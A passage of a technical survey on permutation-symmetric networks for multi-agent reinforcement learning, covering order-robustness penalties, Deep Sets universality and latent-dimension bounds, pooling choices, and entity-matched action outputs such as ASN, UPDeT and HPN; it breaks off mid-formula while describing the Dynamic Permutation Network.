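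A penalty can also reach a low value without the network learning anything about the task. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) studied this in cooperative navigation with a transformer, a network whose self-attention layers compute a weighted average over all elements for each element. A single transformer receives all agents' observations and returns a score for each action of each agent. It adds learned vectors for agent ID and list position to the inputs, so its output can depend on the order of the agents.

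Their two most relevant measurements are action disagreement, which is the share of agents whose preferred action changes when the list is shuffled, and same-action share, which is the fraction of steps on which all agents choose the same action.

| Agents | Penalty weight λ | Return | Action disagreement | Same-action share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −34.7 | 0.498 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −41.8 | 0.196 | 0.739 |
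| 3 | 0.05 | −34.1 | 0.112 | 0.878 |
| 4 | 0 | −58.4 | 0.331 | 0.582 |
| 4 | 0.00025 | −65.0 | 0.369 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | −43.1 | 0.121 | 0.811 |
| 4 | 0.001 | −66.7 | 0.310 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −28.0 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −82.0 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With three agents, a penalty weight of 0.01 cut disagreement from 0.498 to 0.196, but the same-action share rose from 0.187 to 0.739. That variant also trained on shuffled copies, so the penalty may not account for the whole change. With four agents, the same weight eliminated disagreement, and all four chose the same action at every step.

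This can happen because reordering the agents changes nothing if the network returns the same scores z for every agent, so the penalty in the formula is zero. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the agents' outputs more alike, which doesn't help coordination, as well as by teaching the network the useful behavior of responding to what each agent observes regardless of its place in the list.

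Thakur and Singhal tried to counter the collapse with a bonus for differences between the agents' action probabilities. At λ = 0.05 with three agents, it lowered the same-action share only from 0.878 to 0.826, and the average return fell from −34.1 to −48.2. Forcing agents to differ is also wrong in some situations, for example when every agent's landmark lies to the north.

The returns are too noisy to rank the variants. Each three-agent figure comes from three seeds, and at λ = 0.05 the standard deviation of the return across them is 17. Each four-agent row comes from a single seed. The best four-agent return, −28.0, came from a fully collapsed policy, although the paper's text gives λ = 0.0005 as the best result. The collapsed policy used one action for all agents throughout the evaluation, so it did not respond to its observations. It still beat every other four-agent policy, including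 the one without a penalty, which suggests that none of them had learned the task well.

The study also covers only one simulated task, with a policy that sees all agents' observations. But its central warning does not depend on the returns, because the penalty formula gives zero for a policy that ignores its input. Such a policy can also get a perfect score on a test of order sensitivity, so Thakur and Singhal recommend reporting the return and a measure of action diversity alongside that score.

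They also suggest that a network with built-in equivariance may not need a strong penalty, though they did not test such a network. The penalty is always zero in an equivariant network, so it doesn't push the agents toward similar outputs. The architecture forces equal outputs only for agents with the same inputs.

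## Sum pooling and Deep Sets

A network has the symmetry for every setting of its weights, with no shuffling, sorting or penalty, if it merges the entities through an operation that ignores their order. The most common choice is a sum. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, gave the idea its standard form,

f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_m)).

The same network, φ, turns each entity's features into a vector called an embedding. A second network, ρ, turns the sum of the embeddings into the output. The length L of the summed vector is the latent dimension. Reordering the entities only reorders the terms of the sum, so ρ receives the same vector and returns the same output.

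A marine on 5m_vs_6m needs one such sum for its four allies and another for its six enemies. If ρ takes both sums and the marine's own features as input, the network's output is the same for all 17,280 orderings of the allies and enemies. Zaheer and colleagues also allow φ to take context as a second input, so an enemy's embedding can depend on the marine's own health, for example.

Because φ is shared, data from every entity trains the same weights, so the network does not have to learn about each slot separately. The number of weights does not depend on m, and the network can leave dead or unseen units out of the sum.

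Zaheer and colleagues tested how well Deep Sets handles longer lists by training networks to add up at most 10 digits and testing them on up to 100. Deep Sets stayed far more accurate on the long lists than two recurrent networks of similar size, which process the digits one after another. With images of handwritten digits, an error rate of about 1% per image implies a wrong total for about 40% of sets of 50 images (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40), close to the error they observed. The test favors Deep Sets because addition is built into its architecture.

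### What a linear embedding loses

The averaged slot-based layer, (x₁ + … + x_m)W̄, is a Deep Sets sum with a linear φ, so it passes on only the total of each feature. If two enemies have a combined health of 1.1, for example, the total does not show whether one is nearly dead and the other healthy or both are half-healthy.

Sum pooling with a linear φ can lose much of the information a task needs. Suppose two entities each have one feature, drawn independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 30, and the network has to predict the product x₁x₂. Every component of the summed vector has the form a(x₁ + x₂) + 2b, so the input to ρ depends only on s = x₁ + x₂. A sum of 31 can come from 1 and 30, whose product is 30, or from 15 and 16, whose product is 240.

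For each sum s, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average product over all pairs with that sum. Its mean squared error is the variance of the product among those pairs.

1. Let n be the number of ordered pairs with sum s. It rises from 1 at s = 2 to 30 at s = 31 and falls back to 1 at s = 60.
2. Write x₁x₂ = s²/4 − u², where u = (x₁ − x₂)/2. For a fixed s, u takes n equally likely values that lie one unit apart and are centered on zero. The variance of u² is then (n² − 1)(n² − 4)/180.
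3. A pair has the sum s with probability n/900, so the mean squared error is the total of n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)/180 over all s, divided by 900.
4. The expression n(n² − 1)(n² − 4) is the product of the five consecutive numbers from n − 2 to n + 2, which equals 120 × C(n + 2, 5). Each n from 1 to 29 occurs for two values of s, and these binomial coefficients add up to C(32, 6) = 906,192. The case n = 30 occurs once and contributes C(32, 5) = 201,376.

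The minimum error is therefore

120 × (2 × 906,192 + 201,376) / (180 × 900) = 2,013,760 / 1,350 ≈ 1,491.7.

This corresponds to a typical error of about 39 on products that average 240. The products have a variance of about 41,610, so the sum alone accounts for 96% of it. A network with a linear φ can therefore seem to have nearly learned the task and then stop improving, no matter how large ρ is or how much data it gets.

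One more output removes the error. With φ(x) = (x, x²), the summed vector is u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁² + x₂², and

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁² + x₂²)) / 2 = (u² − v)/2.

For 1 and 30, v is 901 and the formula gives (961 − 901)/2 = 30. For 15 and 16, v is 481 and it gives 240. Most networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), and compute piecewise linear functions instead of squares. They can still be exact on this task because a piecewise linear function can pass through any 30 points.

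### Why the form is universal

Zaheer and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant function has the form ρ(Σφ(x)) if the possible entities are countable, meaning each can be assigned its own whole number. Their proof encodes the set as a single number.

1. Give every possible entity x a number c(x) = 1, 2, 3, …, and let φ(x) = 4^(−c(x)).
2. In base 4, the sum then has a 1 at position c(x) for every entity in the set and a 0 everywhere else. The set of entities 1 and 3 gives 1/4 + 1/64 = 0.265625, which is 0.101 in base 4.
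3. Different sets have different sums. Let ρ be the function that reads the set off the digits and returns the value of f for that set.

This version assumes that no two entities are alike. Otherwise, four copies of entity 2 add up to 4/16 = 1/4, the same as one copy of entity 1. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) repairs the proof for finite lists by giving each entity its own prime number p(x) and setting φ(x) = −log p(x). The sum then encodes a product of primes, which has only one factorization. For lists of at most m entities, base m + 1 also works, because each digit can count up to m copies.

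The construction is impractical in a real network. For five entities with 30 possible values, the sum needs 30 digits in base 6, and 6³⁰ is about 2 × 10²³. Double precision keeps only about 16 significant decimal digits, so an entity with value 30 would be lost to rounding when added to an entity with value 1. Wagstaff and colleagues also prove that for some functions of sets of fractions, any φ with a single output must be discontinuous at every point. Networks with the usual activations compute only continuous functions, so the practical question is what continuous φ and ρ can represent.

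The product example extends to m numbers with φ(x) = (x, x², …, x^m). The Newton–Girard formulas convert the m sums of powers into the coefficients of the polynomial (t − x₁)(t − x₂)…(t − x_m), whose roots are the original numbers. For m = 2 the polynomial is t² − ut + (u² − v)/2, whose last term is the product. The roots change continuously with the coefficients, so a continuous ρ can recover the numbers, without their order, and then apply f.

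Zaheer and colleagues used an embedding with m + 1 outputs, one of which only counted the entities. Wagstaff and colleagues showed that m outputs are enough, even if one network handles every set size up to m. Their proof pads smaller sets with a dummy value k outside the normal range and uses φ(x) − φ(k) as the embedding, so the padding adds zero to the sum.

These proofs use powers, which a ReLU network can only approximate on a continuous range. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) proves that no piecewise-linear φ gives every set of numbers from such a range a distinct sum. If φ is linear between 4.2 and 4.8, for example, the pair 4.4 and 4.6 has the same sum of embeddings as the pair 4.2 and 4.8. Some smooth activations do give every set a distinct sum, but never stably, since the sums of two sets can be far closer together than the sets themselves.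 Shared sums matter less for approximation, because adding linear pieces to φ makes the sets that share a sum more alike.

### How long the summed vector must be

Wagstaff and colleagues also prove that if φ and ρ are continuous and the latent dimension is below m, sum pooling cannot represent some continuous symmetric functions of up to m numbers, including the maximum.

1. Suppose ρ(Σφ(x)) equals the maximum for every set of up to m numbers, and that two sets of the same size have equal sums. Their maxima must then be equal.
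2. Subtract φ of that maximum from both sums. The remaining numbers again have equal sums, and so equal maxima. Repeating this step shows that the two sets are identical.
3. The sum therefore gives every set its own vector. The increasing lists x₁ < x₂ < … < x_m fill an m-dimensional region, and no continuous function can map such a region into fewer than m dimensions without sending two points to the same place.

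The last step is easy to picture for two numbers and one latent dimension. Along a closed loop of pairs, the sum varies continuously and returns to its starting value, so it must take the same value at two different points of the loop.

A network does not need to represent the maximum exactly, and the maximum is easy to approximate with a single latent dimension. With φ(x) = e^(ax) and ρ(z) = (log z)/a, where a > 0, the output for m numbers is never below their maximum and exceeds it by at most (log m)/a. For six numbers and a = 20, the error is below 0.09.

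*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* proves that other functions are hard to approximate too. The simplest case is the gap |x₁ − x₂| between two numbers from −1 to 1. If φ has one output, then by continuity some x between −1 and 1 has φ(x) equal to the average of φ(−1) and φ(1). The pair (x, x), with gap 0, then gives the same sum of φ values as the pair (−1, 1), with gap 2. Since ρ returns the same number for both, it is wrong by at least 1 on one of them, and a network that always outputs 1 does no worse. For larger sets, of m numbers, the hard function is the largest number minus the second largest plus the third largest, and so on. A network with m − 1 latent dimensions again has a worst-case error no better than that of a constant.

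These theorems concern the hardest functions to represent. The total and the mean need only one or two latent dimensions at any set size. Even with m dimensions, training may not find suitable functions φ and ρ, and a longer vector may make learning easier.

Wagstaff and colleagues illustrated this by training networks to predict the median of random numbers, with 500 runs for each setting. As the latent dimension grew, the error fell and then levelled off. The latent dimension at which it levelled off rose roughly in proportion to the set size but stayed below it, because the networks could rely on regularities in the random samples. A network trained on sets of 500 numbers returned 0.413 for a set of 200 ones and 300 zeros, whose median is 0.

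The limit is also not a reason to avoid sharing φ. *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Syed, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) proves that m entities with d features each require a latent dimension of at least d(m − 1), even if each position has its own function φ_j. This is because an entity's region of feature space can serve as its label, which lets a symmetric function act like any order-dependent one. A slot-based first layer is a sum with a separate function for each position, and its width h takes the place of L. Both designs have the same bottleneck, which a longer vector widens.

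### Entities with several features

Real entities have several features, and summing powers of each feature separately loses the information about which values belong to the same entity. Suppose a marine faces one enemy at distance 1 with health 0.1 and another at distance 5 with health 1.0. Swapping the two health values creates a very different situation but leaves the sums of powers of distance and of health unchanged. Summing the products of distance and health distinguishes the two situations, giving 5.1 before the swap and 1.5 after.

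Including all such mixed powers up to degree m makes Deep Sets universal, but it requires C(m + d, m) − 1 latent dimensions, a number that grows exponentially when m and d grow together. *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Zweig and Bruna, 2022) constructs a symmetric function whose average square is 1 and proves that Deep Sets approximates it with a mean squared error of at least 1/12 unless L reaches about exp(min(d, √m))/m², up to constants in the exponent, however large or deep φ and ρ are. A network that applies φ to pairs of entities and sums over all pairs can approximate the same function as closely as desired with L = 1, at a size that grows only polynomially in m, d and the inverse of the error.

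Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*, reached the opposite conclusion about Deep Sets, proving that a latent dimension of at most m⁴d² is enough to represent any continuous symmetric function exactly. Each output of φ is the exponential of a weighted combination of the features. A second version uses powers of such combinations and needs at most m⁵d² dimensions. The combinations preserve the link between features, which is lost when each feature is summed separately. In the example, distance plus health is 1.1 and 6.0 before the exchange, with squares that add up to 37.21, and 2.0 and 5.1 after it, with squares that add up to 30.01.

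Zweig and Bruna assume complex-valued inputs and analytic activations, which are smooth functions that a power series describes. An analytic function of a complex number cannot return the number's real part, whereas a real-valued network that receives the real and imaginary parts as two inputs can ignore one of them. Wang and colleagues allow real inputs and any continuous ρ, which is closer to multi-agent practice, where inputs are real and ReLU is common. The exponential lower bound therefore does not apply to ordinary multi-agent networks. However, ρ may have to be very complicated, and Wang and colleagues leave its size open.

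Syed and colleagues list a much better upper bound from Dym and Gortler, who showed that 2md + 1 dimensions are enough. Together with the new lower bound of d(m − 1), this determines the required latent dimension up to a constant factor when entities have more than one feature. The table applies the formulas to the six enemies on 5m_vs_6m, which have four informative features each, and to a larger case.

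| Bound | Formula | 6 entities, 4 features | 30 entities, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mixed powers (enough) | C(m + d, m) − 1 | 209 | about 47 trillion |
| Exponentials of combinations (enough) | m⁴d² | 20,736 | 324,000,000 |
| Dym and Gortler (enough) | 2md + 1 | 49 | 1,201 |
| Lower bound (necessary) | d(m − 1) | 20 | 580 |

For six enemies, the polynomial bound m⁴d² is about a hundred times larger than the exponential one, so the growth rate alone is a poor guide for small teams. A summed vector of 64 numbers is modest for a neural network, yet it exceeds the 49 that are enough to represent every continuous symmetric function of these enemies.

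### Comparing pairs and counting parameters

Even when the latent dimension is large enough, summing over single entities makes some relations hard to learn. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) illustrates this with the task of detecting whether two entities are equal. Suppose g(x, y) is zero exactly when x = y, and g(x, y) = f(x) + f(y) for some f. Setting y = x gives 2f(x) = 0 for every x, so g is zero everywhere, a contradiction. The sum alone therefore cannot represent this comparison, and ρ has to compute it from the totals. This is easy for two numbers, since (x₁ − x₂)² = 2v − u² in the notation of the product example. It becomes harder with many entities, and in experiments on finding the furthest pair of objects, networks that process pairs generalized better than Deep Sets.

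Theory does not yet show how much pairwise networks reduce the latent dimension needed for ordinary inputs. Syed and colleagues prove the first lower bound for these networks, which grows roughly with the square root of dm. For six enemies with four features, the bound is only two dimensions, and the best general guarantee is still the Deep Sets result that 49 dimensions are enough.

Siegel, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning*, compare how many parameters Deep Sets and an ordinary ReLU network need to approximate symmetric functions. They limit how fast the functions' output can change by requiring |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^α for some α between 0 and 1. To approximate every such function within ε, both networks need about (1/ε)^(md/2α) parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Sharing φ doesn't change this rate because symmetry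 reduces the number of distinct inputs but not their md dimensions, which set the exponent. Siegel and colleagues expect the benefit of symmetry to be that training needs less data and succeeds more easily, though they caution that the rate leaves out constants, which may make a real difference at practical sizes.

### Sum, mean or maximum

The mean or maximum of each component also does not depend on the order of the entities. If the number of entities never changes, the mean is the sum divided by a constant, and ρ can make up for the difference. The choice between sum and mean matters when the number varies, as it does within a single battle when units die or leave the marine's sight.

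The table shows three invented views, with the embedding φ(x) = (1, health) for the sum and health alone for the other two.

| Health of the enemies in view | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1.0 | (2, 1.2) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0 | (4, 2.4) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.6, 1.0 | (2, 1.6) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The sum distinguishes all three views, and its first component is the number of enemies. The mean is the same for two enemies as for four, and the maximum is the same for all three views. A marine deciding whether to retreat needs the count, so a designer who uses the mean or the maximum should add the number of entities as a separate input. With the sum, ρ can compute the mean by dividing the second component by the first.

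Wagstaff and colleagues prove a related result for max pooling, which cannot compute an exact total over m entities with fewer than m latent dimensions. Each component of the pooled vector takes its value from one entity, so with fewer than m components, at least one entity contributes nothing that the others do not already supply. Replacing that entity with a copy of another leaves the pooled vector unchanged but changes the total. For example, max pooling cannot give the exact total health of six enemies with fewer than six latent dimensions, whatever φ is. It also cannot count enemies with identical features, however many dimensions it has.

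Unlike the sum, the mean stays about the same size as teams grow. If φ returns values around 1, the sum is around 5 for 5 agents and around 50 for 50, so a ρ trained on 5 agents would receive inputs far outside its training range when given 50. But the mean dilutes rare signals. If one component of φ is 1 for an enemy about to die and 0 otherwise, one such enemy gives a mean of 0.17 among 6 enemies and 0.02 among 50, while the sum and the maximum are 1 in both cases.

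*Large-Scale Multi-Agent Deep FBSDEs* (Chen, Wang et al., 2021) uses mean pooling in a simulated lending game with up to 3,000 banks. Each bank's network averages the embeddings of all the other banks and combines the result with the bank's own features. The method's advantage over a version without pooling grew with the number of banks. The mean suits this game unusually well because each bank's reserves and costs depend on the other banks only through the average reserve.

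No pooling function is best for every task. According to *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), later reimplementations of Deep Sets gave comparable results with sum, mean and max pooling. Zaheer and colleagues found that max pooling worked better in some applications.

### A layer with one output per entity

The form ρ(Σφ(x)) gives one output for the whole set. A layer that returns one output per entity should be permutation-equivariant, and Zaheer and colleagues identified which ordinary layers are. They considered a layer y = σ(Θx), where x contains one number per entity, Θ is an m × m weight matrix, and σ is a one-to-one activation, such as a sigmoid, applied to each output separately.

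1. Reordering the inputs must have the same effect as reordering the outputs, so ΘP = PΘ for every permutation matrix P. Equivalently, Θ must stay the same when its rows and columns are reordered together.
2. Exchanging entities i and j exchanges the diagonal entries Θᵢᵢ and Θⱼⱼ, so all diagonal entries are equal.
3. Some permutation moves any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position, so all off-diagonal entries are equal too.

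Two free weights remain, and the layer becomes

yᵢ = σ(λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + … + x_m)).

Each entity's output is the sum of its own term and a pooled term shared by all entities. For six enemies, this reduces the weight matrix from 36 free weights to 2, λ and γ. When entities have several features, λ and γ become matrices whose size does not depend on the number of entities, m. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) writes the layer as a linear function of xᵢ plus another of the sum over the other entities, which is the same family with the weights regrouped. A stack of such layers is still equivariant, and a final pooling step makes it invariant. Segol and Lipman proved that these stacks can approximate any continuous equivariant function.

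A current version for multi-agent learning is the Global-Local layer that Xu and colleagues designed for a centralized policy, which takes the observations of all N agents and returns outputs for each of them:

yᵢ = v(xᵢ) + tanh(w(mean of x₁, …, x_N)).

Here v and w are one-layer networks shared by all agents. In any equivariant network, agent i's output depends on its own input xᵢ and on the whole list of inputs, regardless of their order. So for a fixed xᵢ the Deep Sets form applies, but with a different φ and ρ for each possible xᵢ. Xu and colleagues make this practical by using a single φ and ρ for all agents and adding terms that depend on xᵢ. Because they pool with a mean instead of a sum, the added term inside the pooling is constant across the average, so they can move it into v. They prefer the mean because a sum grows with the number of agents and a maximum is not differentiable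 everywhere. The tanh keeps every component of the pooled term between −1 and 1 so that an agent's own observation, which is often more informative, has more influence.

Xu and colleagues state that the resulting network is not a universal approximator of equivariant functions, especially with the tanh. A single layer is restricted because yᵢ − yⱼ = v(xᵢ) − v(xⱼ) for any two agents, whatever the others observe. In a warehouse, if a shelf became free, the layer would raise the score for moving toward it by the same amount for nearby and distant robots. Stacking layers loosens the restriction, since a nonlinear v in the next layer can combine the pooled information with the robot's own features. The design still improved on decentralized policies in several benchmarks, but it needs every agent's observation at every step, so the agents have to communicate while they act.

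## Action outputs that follow the order of the entities

Sum pooling removes the order of the enemies from everything a network computes afterwards. This suits a marine's move values, but its attack values have to be in the same order as the enemies, so a network with a pooled input needs an output layer that takes the order into account again.

### Actions with and without a target

Hao and colleagues divide each agent's actions into two groups. Entity-tied actions correspond one to one with entities, such as "attack enemy k" in SMAC or "pass to teammate k" in football. The other actions, such as moving and stopping, are not tied to a particular entity.

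In SMAC, the share of actions tied to entities grows with the number of enemies, because every map has the same six other actions (*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Attacks make up 6 of the 12 actions on 5m_vs_6m and 30 of the 36 on 27m_vs_30m.

Several actions can also be tied to the same entity. In Neural MMO, a simulated world in which two teams of three fight on a grid, each agent has three kinds of attack for each of its three opponents, so nine of its 14 actions are attacks. Swapping two opponents must then swap their blocks of three values. Hao and colleagues wrote a separate equivariant output module for the medivac's healing actions, which target allies.

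### Two propositions about a pooled input

Hao and colleagues describe an agent's network as four parts. An input layer A turns the observation o into a vector, a backbone B processes that vector into h, an output layer C computes the values of the moves, and an output layer D computes the values of the attacks.

**Proposition 1.** If A is permutation-invariant, the move values are too, whatever B and C compute. The proof is one line. Since A(σ·o) = A(o) for every reordering σ,

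C(B(A(σ·o))) = C(B(A(o))).

The same line holds with D in place of C, so an ordinary output layer also makes the attack values invariant, when they should follow the order of the entities.

**Proposition 2.** If A is permutation-invariant, D can be equivariant and assign different values to different attacks only if it receives the entities as an additional input. Without them, D computes the attack values y from h alone, so y stays the same when a permutation σ reorders the enemies. Equivariance requires y to become σ·y, so y = σ·y for every σ. Choosing the σ that exchanges enemies i and j gives yᵢ = yⱼ, so every attack must have the same value.

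The simplest remedy applies one shared function g to every enemy:

Q(attack enemy j) = g(h, xⱼ).

Here h is a summary of the whole scene that does not depend on the order of the entities, and xⱼ contains the features of the target. Reordering the entities changes only which features each output is computed from. In principle, nothing is lost if h is long enough to describe all the entities.

This solution leaves the backbone unchanged, which Hao and colleagues consider an advantage because existing algorithms often put their recurrent layers there. The second proposition concerns only networks that pool their input, so another option is to keep a separate vector for each entity all the way to the output.

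### Exchanging two enemies

In this example with invented numbers, a marine sees enemy A, with health 0.1 at distance 4, and enemy B, with health 1.0 at distance 2. The network sums the enemies' features, giving 1.1 for health and 6 for distance, and the backbone turns these totals into h = (−2, −0.25, 5).

Let the output layer describe each enemy by the vector (health, distance, 1) and take its dot product with h:

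- Enemy A: −2 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 4 + 5 = 3.8
- Enemy B: −2 × 1.0 − 0.25 × 2 + 5 = 2.5

If the two enemies swap places in the list, the totals and h stay the same, and the two values swap places. An ordinary output layer has separate fixed weights for each attack, so the same h would give the same values in the same order, which would be wrong if the swapped values are correct and differ from each other.

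| Output layer | List A, B | List B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with each enemy's features | 3.8 (A), 2.5 (B) | 2.5 (B), 3.8 (A) |
| Fixed weights, trained only on the list A, B | 3.8 (A), 2.5 (B) | 3.8 (B), 2.5 (A) |
| Fixed weights, trained equally on both lists | 3.15 (A), 3.15 (B) | 3.15 (B), 3.15 (A) |

If the layer is trained on only one order, the marine fires at the healthy enemy when the order changes. If the layer is trained on both, it can at best predict the average, so the marine no longer favors the dying enemy. More data does not help, because h is the same for both orders.

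Unlike a single Global-Local layer, the dot product also lets the comparison between targets depend on the situation. If the marine is badly hurt and distant fights have become risky, the backbone may return h = (−0.5, −1, 5) instead. Enemy A is then worth 0.95 and enemy B still 2.5, so the marine prefers B, the closer one.

### Three ways to score a target

*Action Semantics Network* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) is based on the premise that the value of attacking an enemy depends mainly on that enemy and the agent's own situation, while information about other units may only add noise. The main part of the network (ASN) takes the full observation, computes a vector e(o) and outputs the values of the moves. A smaller sub-module takes only the features of enemy j and computes a vector of the same length. The value of attacking enemy j is the dot product of the two vectors. If several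 actions apply to the same target, the sub-module outputs one vector for each action.

In the basic version every target has its own sub-module, so the weights are tied to input positions. Wang and colleagues therefore share one sub-module among identical targets, or one per type in mixed teams. When the enemies are reordered, each attack value then moves with its enemy. The network is still not fully equivariant, because its main part reads the observation as a concatenated list, so reordering produces a different vector e(o) and can change all the values.

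*UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a transformer that keeps one vector per entity throughout, with each vector also taking in information about the other entities. The network then matches each group of actions with one entity. With three marines on each side, the acting marine's output vector gives the values of moving and stopping, and each enemy's output vector gives the value of attacking that enemy. The network discards the output vectors of the two allies, since no action targets them. This loses little information, because the attention layers have already passed the allies' information to the other vectors.

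The Hyper Policy Network (HPN) of Hao and colleagues pools the input and uses a hypernetwork for the output. The hypernetwork takes the features of enemy j and returns the weights w(xⱼ) that the output layer multiplies by h.

| Network | Value of attacking enemy j | Effect of reordering the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| ASN with a shared sub-module | e(o) · g(xⱼ) | Values follow the enemies, but e(o) also changes |
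| UPDeT | Linear function of enemy j's output vector | Values follow the enemies exactly |
| HPN | h · w(xⱼ) | Values follow the enemies exactly |

The first and third formulas have the same form because, with one attack per enemy, generating output weights from the target's features is the same as taking a dot product with an embedding of the target. The important difference is that h does not depend on the order of the enemies and e(o) does.

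Park and colleagues likewise combine an order-free summary with a dot product for each entity. Papers outside this line of work also use such outputs. *VISTA* (2026) assigns sensors to objects in orbit by comparing a vector for the sensor's current state with a vector for each candidate object. The action "hold", which keeps the sensor where it is, has no target, so its score depends only on the sensor's state. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which also follow the order of the candidates because the normalizing sum is the same in every order. In *TacticCraft* (2025), which covers the full game of StarCraft II, the network finds the target by matching a vector for the chosen action against a vector for each unit.

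The three designs also differ in how they store memory. The StarCraft version of ASN has a recurrent layer for each enemy, and Hu and colleagues tested a variant of UPDeT with a separate memory for each entity. Each of these memories is tied to a position in the list, so an enemy must keep its position throughout the battle, as it does in SMAC. The standard version of UPDeT, which has one common memory, learned faster than the variant and reached almost the same final performance. HPN keeps one memory computed from the pooled input, so the order may change at every step. But its output weights depend only on the marine's current observation of the target, so information in memory about a particular enemy is hard to connect to the attack on it.

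### What matching actions to entities achieves

Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of using the target's own features on a map with 15 marines on each side. Unlike the standard benchmark, their version let agents choose impossible actions, such as attacking an enemy out of range, and an agent that did so stood still. QMIX won about 80% of battles with ASN and about 20% without it. Agents chose valid actions 71.9% of the time with ASN and 44.3% without it. Some of the gain therefore came from learning when an attack is possible, which the standard benchmark makes unnecessary by blocking impossible actions, but ASN also did better when those actions were blocked.

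Wang and colleagues tested how the trained networks' attack values respond to changes in the enemies. When they moved a single enemy away from a marine, ASN's value for attacking it fell with distance and levelled off beyond the attack range, while the ordinary network's value hardly changed. When they varied the health of two enemies, ASN gave the higher value to attacking the weaker one, while the ordinary network always gave the higher value to attacking enemy 1.

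A fixed preference of this kind can be useful. If five marines all prefer the lowest-numbered enemy in range, they will often shoot at the same one, which is what an outnumbered team needs. An equivariant network cannot use the numbering to coordinate, so the marines have to choose a common target by its features, for example the weakest enemy or the one furthest north.

Hu and colleagues removed the matching from UPDeT in two ways. In one variant, they merged all the output vectors into one before computing the action values, which performed worse than an ordinary recurrent network. If the merging ignores order, the first proposition explains why, since the attack values cannot then follow the enemies. In the other variant, they kept the vectors separate but no longer computed each attack's value from its target's vector. This variant also performed worse than the recurrent network. Attention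 gives each vector some information about all the enemies, but evidently that did not make up for using the wrong vector.

### Passing without choosing the receiver

Google Research Football, another benchmark, is a simulated football game with 19 actions, including long, high and short passes. A pass ought to be tied to a teammate, but the player chooses only the type of pass and the game selects the receiver.

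Hao and colleagues score each type of pass for every teammate, using weights generated from that teammate's features, and then take the maximum over the teammates. If the scores for a short pass to three teammates are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the value of a short pass is 0.8. Park and colleagues use the mean in their football network, which would give 0.4.

Neither result depends on the order of the teammates, and neither should, because the action "short pass" does not specify a receiver. By the first proposition, an ordinary output layer on a pooled input would have been symmetric too. The extra step lets the network evaluate each possible receiver separately. The maximum is accurate if the game sends the ball to the teammate with the highest score, and too high otherwise. Training can correct the merged value by lowering the individual scores, but each score then no longer measures the value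 of a pass to that teammate. Neither paper compares the two rules in otherwise identical networks, so the good results of both in football do not show which rule is better.

### Adding the output layer to Deep Sets

Hao and colleagues isolated the effect of the output layer with a Deep Sets version of QMIX, called SET-QMIX, which computes the attack values with ordinary fixed weights. On 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, they compared four agent networks, which otherwise followed the same training method:

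| Network | Input layer | Attack outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SET-QMIX | Shared embedding, summed | Fixed weights | Below plain QMIX |
| QMIX | Slot-based | Fixed weights | Baseline |
| HPN-SET-QMIX | Shared embedding, summed | Generated for each enemy | Above plain QMIX |
| HPN-QMIX | Generated for each entity, summed | Generated for each enemy | Best |

The ranking comes from learning curves, each the median of five training runs. Changing only the output layer lifted the Deep Sets network from below plain QMIX to above it. Hao and colleagues attribute the poor results of SET-QMIX to the limited capacity of a shared embedding. Their ablation suggests that the output was at least as important, because HPN-SET-QMIX has the same shared embedding and still beats QMIX. With fixed output weights, a pooled network has no information about which enemy each attack would hit, which a slot-based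 network could learn.

Their broader comparison on four SMAC maps fits this explanation. The QMIX variants that match attacks to enemies, including HPN, UPDeT and ASN, generally did better than plain QMIX. Two variants with an invariant input and ordinary outputs, one using Deep Sets and the other a graph network, generally did worse.

The remaining gap between HPN-SET-QMIX and HPN-QMIX comes from the input layer, the only part that differs. With VDN in place of QMIX, the new output layer again raised the Deep Sets version above the baseline on 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but that version still fell short of the full method, most clearly on 6h_vs_8z. The shared layer in these tests is linear, and an output layer that processes each enemy again cannot fully recover the information a linear embedding loses.

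## Weights chosen or generated for each entity

A linear Deep Sets layer multiplies every entity's features by the same matrix, while a slot-based layer uses a separate matrix for each position in the list. Hao and colleagues propose two input layers in which the matrix depends on the entity's own features. An enemy gets the same matrix at any position in the list, so reordering the list only reorders the terms of a sum.

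### Choosing one of m matrices

The Dynamic Permutation Network (DPN) keeps the m matrices W₁, …, W_m of a slot-based layer but no longer ties them to positions.

1. A small selector network, the same for all entities, turns the features x_j into m scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p(x_j).
2. The layer picks the matrix with the highest probability. Let p̂(x_j) be the vector with a 1 for that matrix and a 0 for every other.
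3. The layer multiplies each entity by its chosen matrix and adds up the results:

z = Σ_j x_j (Σ_k p̂_k(x_j) W_k).

Two entities can choose the same matrix, and some matrices may go unused.

The difficulty lies in training the selector. A small change in the scores usually leaves the highest one where it was, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. DPN gets around this with a straight-through estimator, which computes

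p̂ − stop(p) + p,

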